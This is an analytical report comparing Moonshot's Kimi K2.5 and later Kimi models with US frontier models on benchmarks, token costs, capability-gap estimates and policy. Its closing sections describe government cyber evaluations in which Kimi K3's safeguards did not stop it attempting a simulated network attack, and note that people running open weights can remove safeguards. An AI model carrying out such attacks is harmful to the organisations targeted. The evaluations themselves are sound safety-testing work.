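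Moonshot ran the full set in about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each. It published the verifier alongside K2.6, except for the SWE-bench check, which needs a separate environment for running code.

The verifier tests whether a host's copy behaves like Moonshot's own service. Because it takes that service as the standard, it can't confirm that the scores in the K2.5 table are right, especially those that came from an unpublished setup.

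### Did K2.5 cost only a fraction as much?

In its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot claims "strong performance at a fraction of the cost" on Humanity's Last Exam, BrowseComp and SWE-bench Verified. K2.5's tokens were cheap, at $0.60 per million for input and $3 per million for output. One developer put its price at an eighth of Claude Opus 4.5's. But the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses.

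In Moonshot's tests without tools, K2.5 used 1.4 to 2 times as many output tokens as Gemini 3 Pro:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 16,000 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 36,000 | 37,000 | 18,000 | 27,000 |
| LiveCodeBench | 18,000 | 25,000 | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 14,000 | 13,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

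On AIME, a mathematics competition, K2.5 scored 96.1% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0%. K2.5 used 25,000 tokens per question, which cost 7.5 cents at $3 per million tokens. Gemini used 15,000, which cost 18 cents at Google's price of $12 per million. K2.5's price per token was a quarter of Gemini's, but because it used more tokens, its cost per question was slightly over 40% of Gemini's.

Moonshot has tried to shorten its models' reasoning with a training method called Toggle, which alternates between two phases. In the first phase, on problems the model already solves often enough, a correct answer earns a reward only if it stays within a token budget. In the second, the model can reason at full length, so that it doesn't lose the ability to reason longer on hard problems. In a test on K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of accuracy.

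The cost of running the Artificial Analysis index is a broader measure because the index covers ten tests. K2.5 cost $371 to run, which was cheap for its level of performance. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each cost more than four times as much, while two weaker open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each cost less than $75.

K2.5 generated 89 million tokens on the index, compared with an average of 15 million for large open-weight models, though that average includes models that don't reason before answering and so write far less. *Kimi K2.5*, an article published on Hugging Face two weeks after launch, called this verbosity the model's main issue. But K2.5 used about 82 million tokens for reasoning, fewer than K2 Thinking's 95 million and GLM-4.7's 160 million.

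Failed attempts raise a model's cost per solved task, but here the effect is small. In the SWE-bench maintainers' runs, K2.5 solved 70.8% of tasks and Claude solved 76.8%. If K2.5 costs a quarter as much as Claude per attempt, it costs 27% as much per solved task. The time people spend dealing with the extra failures could matter more.

#### What would a search cost?

Costs add up differently in searches because the model has to reread its history at every step. If each step adds 3,000 tokens, a 50-step search takes in 150,000 new tokens but rereads nearly 3.7 million old ones. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* reports that Moonshot charges a discounted $0.10 per million tokens for text its servers have recently processed and stored. The input would cost about 46 cents, or $2.30 without the discount.

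If Agent Swarm used six helpers that each took 50 such steps, the input would cost about $2.75 with the discount, plus the coordinator's share. If five helpers split the original 50 steps evenly, the input cost would fall to about 16 cents, because each helper would reread a much shorter history. A swarm's cost depends on how much extra searching it does, and Moonshot hasn't disclosed what its swarm runs cost.

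Moonshot's low prices may also be temporary, as the Hugging Face article suggested the company might be selling at a loss to attract users. But customers don't depend on Moonshot's pricing, because the model is open-weight and other companies can host it. In February 2026, the hosting company DeepInfra charged $0.90 per million tokens for a mix of three parts input to one part output, compared with Moonshot's $1.20.

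## What did the scores say about the gap between Chinese open and US closed models?

K2.5 led on Humanity's Last Exam for nine days, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Opus 4.6 outscored K2.5 on both tests in Moonshot's "global" claim, and Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Opus 4.6*, claimed first place on each. Two weeks later, a Google model also outscored K2.5 on both tests, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026).

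| Model | Released | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | BrowseComp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 30.1 | 50.2 | 74.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 40.0 | 53.0 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 33.2 | 49.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 44.4 | 51.4 | 85.9 |

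On BrowseComp, K2.5 also led the standard versions of other models for nine days, but it never led if GPT-5.2 Pro is included.

Claude Opus 4.6 beat K2.5 by 8.8 points on BrowseComp, or about 5.5 standard errors. Its margin on the exam with tools was 2.8 points, or about two standard errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 1.2 points, so K2.5 was still roughly level with the best models on that test in late February. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Opus, had nearly matched K2.5 on both tests by then.

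Anthropic let Opus 4.6 search the web, open pages and run code. Whenever the text reached 50,000 tokens, the software replaced older material with a summary. The model could use up to 3 million tokens in total on the exam and 10 million on BrowseComp. Anthropic also blocked a list of websites during the exam, had another Claude model check every transcript for leaked answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Google used code and search with a blocklist for the exam, and search, Python and a browser for BrowseComp.

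Opus 4.6 could probably search for longer than K2.5. At 3,000 tokens per step, K2.5's limit of 500 tool calls comes to about 1.5 million tokens. Anthropic found that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million made a substantial difference on very hard questions, so part of Opus 4.6's 8.8-point margin may come from longer searches.

In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 scored about 20 points higher than Opus 4.5 at the same average token use. If that difference holds at the highest limit, Opus 4.5 would score about 64%, which is above the 57.8% in Moonshot's table but still 11 points below K2.5. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google's model card lists 59.2%, the same figure Moonshot used.

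### How do researchers measure a gap in months?

One way to measure the gap is to take a Chinese model's score, find the date when US models first reached it, and count the months from then to the Chinese model's release. scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long the trailing developer will need to reach today's best score, which is less certain because it is a forecast.

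Companies release models weeks or months apart, so the matching date usually falls between two releases. Counting from the first US model above the score gives the shortest gap, and counting from the last one below it gives the longest. A researcher can also interpolate between the two or fit a trend line through many releases.

K2.5 trailed on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 76.8%. OpenAI had reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. US models therefore passed 76.8% between those dates, so K2.5 was between 2.1 and 5.7 months behind.

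On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap depends on whether K2.5 can use tools such as search. With tools, K2.5 was nine days ahead of the first US model to reach its score. Without tools, it was at least 70 days behind, because Gemini 3 Pro had already passed its score of 30.1% by 18 November.

The size of the gap in months also depends on how fast scores are rising. On BrowseComp, OpenAI went from 50.8% with GPT-5.1 to 65.8% with GPT-5.2 in four weeks. K2.5's 9.1-point lead over GPT-5.2 was statistically large, but smaller than that 15-point gain. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 scored 80.9% and 80.8%. When scores have nearly stopped rising, a trailing model can take a long time to close a gap of a few points, or can close it while the leaders improve in ways the test doesn't measure.

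### Where did K2.5 fall on a broader index?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. In the usual form of this method, called item response theory, the expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

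Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is the benchmark's slope. Epoch's software finds the capabilities that best fit all the published scores at once. A model doesn't need a result on every benchmark, and a high score on an easy test adds little to its estimated capability.

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed US ones on this index by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch made that estimate before K2.5 came out. The estimate compares countries, so it includes some closed Chinese models.

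K2.5's gap is close to the average. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, K2.5 scores 148.2, between OpenAI's o3-pro (147.5, released on 10 June 2025) and GPT-5 (150.0, released on 7 August 2025). It came out 231 days after o3-pro and 173 days after GPT-5, so the gap is between 5.7 and 7.6 months. Linear interpolation between the two models puts a US score of 148.2 in late June 2025, which makes the gap 7.0 months.

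The 90% interval for K2.5's score runs from 146.7 to 149.4, which corresponds to a gap of 6.1 to 9.5 months if the US scores are exactly right. The US scores are uncertain too, and Epoch revises its scores as new results arrive. K2 Thinking's score rose by 1.1 points between the two datasets, which equals about four weeks of progress at the US frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

Among its January rivals, K2.5 was closer to Claude Opus 4.5 than to Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 scores 150.0 on the index, less than 2 points above K2.5, and their intervals overlap. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are both about 5 points above K2.5.

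The index shows a larger gap than Moonshot's headline scores partly because it covers more of K2.5's weaknesses. When scaling01 calculated an early index score for Kimi K3, the available results included advanced mathematics, chess puzzles and SimpleQA Verified, the factual recall test on which K2.5 did badly, but not BrowseComp. Someone who mainly wants a model for web searches would learn more from BrowseComp than from the index.

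### Do published scores make the gap look too small?

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. According to Digital Today (2026), CAISI placed V4 Pro at about the level of GPT-5 and about 200 points above K2.5.

On CAISI's scale, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, so a 200-point gap means about a 3.2-fold difference. With a gap that size, K2.5 should solve about 24% of a set of tasks if V4 Pro solves half. Epoch's index puts the two models 1 point apart, with overlapping intervals. CAISI's result implies that K2.5 was well below GPT-5, which came out almost six months earlier, so K2.5 was probably further behind the US models than Epoch's estimate of seven months.

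CAISI's scale relies partly on tests that the public can't see. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a newer Chinese open-weight model with US models on two programming tests, the public SWE-bench Verified and CAISI's private PortBench. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language and must pass hidden tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
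| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one, PortBench. Its maker, Z.ai, had placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Contamination or tuning to public tests could explain this. PortBench may also be harder, which would leave more room for differences between strong and weak models to show. CAISI didn't report a PortBench score for K2.5, so the result is only indirect evidence about Moonshot.

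scaling01 gives several other reasons to think the gap is larger than the scores suggest:

- US developers spend longer on safety testing, which could add about a month.
- They may have stronger models that they haven't released. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.
- Most benchmarks ignore how many tokens a model needs and how much it costs to run.
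- Developers choose which tests to publish. Moonshot's 35 tests for K3 included 24 on vision or agentic tasks and none on computer security or long documents.

The argument about unreleased models cuts both ways, since Chinese companies also finish their models before they announce them.

The gap may also be smaller than measured, because outside testers may not get the best performance out of an open-weight model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. A tester who didn't know about that prompt would have overestimated the gap.

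The gap also depends on which US model is used for comparison. GPT-5.2 Pro led Epoch's index when K2.5 came out, at 155.1, but it cost many times more per token, so a customer with a fixed budget might never have considered it.

The seven-month gap is an average over many abilities, so it can hide both strengths and weaknesses. K2.5's results on search and documents were close to the best available in January 2026, but it scored only 11.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5.2 had scored 52.9% the month before.

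### Did later Kimi models close the gap?

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 and announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The table below applies the same interpolation to Epoch's September data for these and the two earlier models. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the Kimi scores.

| Model | Index score | Best US score at the time | Months behind | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
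| Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 6.9 | 5.1–9.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 7.0 | 6.1–9.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 6.1 | 5.3–8.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.9 | 3.8–7.3 |

The gap seems to have narrowed from seven months to five, but the ranges overlap, so the trend is uncertain. In points, it grew from 4.2 for K2 Thinking to 7.6 for K2.6, then shrank to 5.2 for K3. The two measures differ because the US frontier advanced unevenly.

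K2.6 was closer to the leaders on web design. In late April it ranked sixth of 67 models on a leaderboard where people compare two web pages without knowing which model made them, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7, released four days before K2.6, was 36 Elo points ahead, so people would be expected to prefer its page about 55% of the time. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.7 led K2.6 by about 5 points, and GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6, led it by nearly 8.

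K3 caused much more excitement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading US models in web design and, in text comparisons by the evaluator Arena, ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 while costing 40% less. K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp, about 16 points above K2.5 and 5 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro's February result.

scaling01 calculated K3's gap with two different indices the week it came out. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch's, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Agents and short coding tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was strong in both. (Artificial Analysis changed its index during 2026, so K3's score there can't be compared with K2.5's 47.)

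The gap was wider still in computer security. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models.

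Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, too late for Epoch's September data. The closed models had also improved since K3. Claude Opus 5, released eight days after K3, scored 161.6 on the index, about 4 points more than K3. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a product page that also lists newer models, describes the later Opus 5.5 as equal to Claude Fable 5.1 on most work and 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5. By December, K3.1 Pro was also competing with GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. K3's five-month gap may no longer apply, so the gap for K3.1 Pro would have to be measured against these newer models.

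K2.5 stayed at the top among open-weight models longer than it kept its global leads. On Epoch's index, no open-weight model scored higher until GLM-5.1 on 7 April, ten weeks after K2.5's release.

### What did the results mean for policy?

According to Axios, US policymakers and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. K2.5's two headline leads alone would suggest that the gap had disappeared in January 2026. But on Epoch's index K2.5 was seven months behind, which is within that range, so policymakers had little reason to change the estimate. They had more reason to change it after K3, which was five months behind and so below the range.

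#### Export controls

The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and strong Chinese models raise the question of whether the restrictions work. Epoch estimates that training took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations for K2 Thinking and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. K2.5's additional training, with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, would have taken about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding the K2 Thinking figure brings the total to roughly 7 × 10²⁴, about a tenth of GPT-5's.

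If these estimates are roughly right, Moonshot came within about seven months of the frontier with far less computing power than OpenAI used. A critic of export controls could conclude that limiting chips doesn't stop a capable company. A supporter could answer that Moonshot would have done better with more chips, and that the controls may be why it was behind. K2.5's scores fit both arguments, because nobody knows what Moonshot would have built without the restrictions.

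If Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, K2.5's scores partly reflect US computing power. scaling01 considers this kind of training, called distillation, one possible reason for the fast progress of Chinese models since autumn 2025. Another is that catching up is easier than leading, since the leaders have already shown what works.

Chips also matter after training. scaling01 points out that a country with more and faster chips can run more copies of a model, and run them faster. Benchmarks test one model at a time, so two countries' models could score the same even if one country can get much more work done with AI.

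#### The spread of strong open-weight models

CAISI had said K2 Thinking showed "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more companies building models near the open-weight frontier. The open-weight models that Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek released in April 2026 support that reading. All three scored higher than K2.5 on Epoch's index and were within 2 points of each other. A policy aimed at one company would have had little effect on the supply of such models.

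The gap in months between open-weight and closed models is also roughly how long governments and companies have to prepare before anyone can download abilities that first appeared in closed models. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that, in computer security, recent open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. That estimate comes from 70 narrow tests, and the gap was somewhat longer on simulated attacks with many steps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes K3's results as consistent with this pattern.

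A model well behind the frontier can still pose a security risk. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The network was small and had no active defenders, so the result doesn't mean that K3 could break into a well-protected company. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the simulated attack, and people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards.

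K2.5's headline scores are weak evidence about the risk of cyberattacks, since none of the five tests measures the ability to attack computer systems. They show that, by January 2026, anyone with the hardware could run a model that searched the web and read documents about as well as the best closed models. Epoch's index suggests that K2.5's general ability was closer to that of US models from summer 2025.
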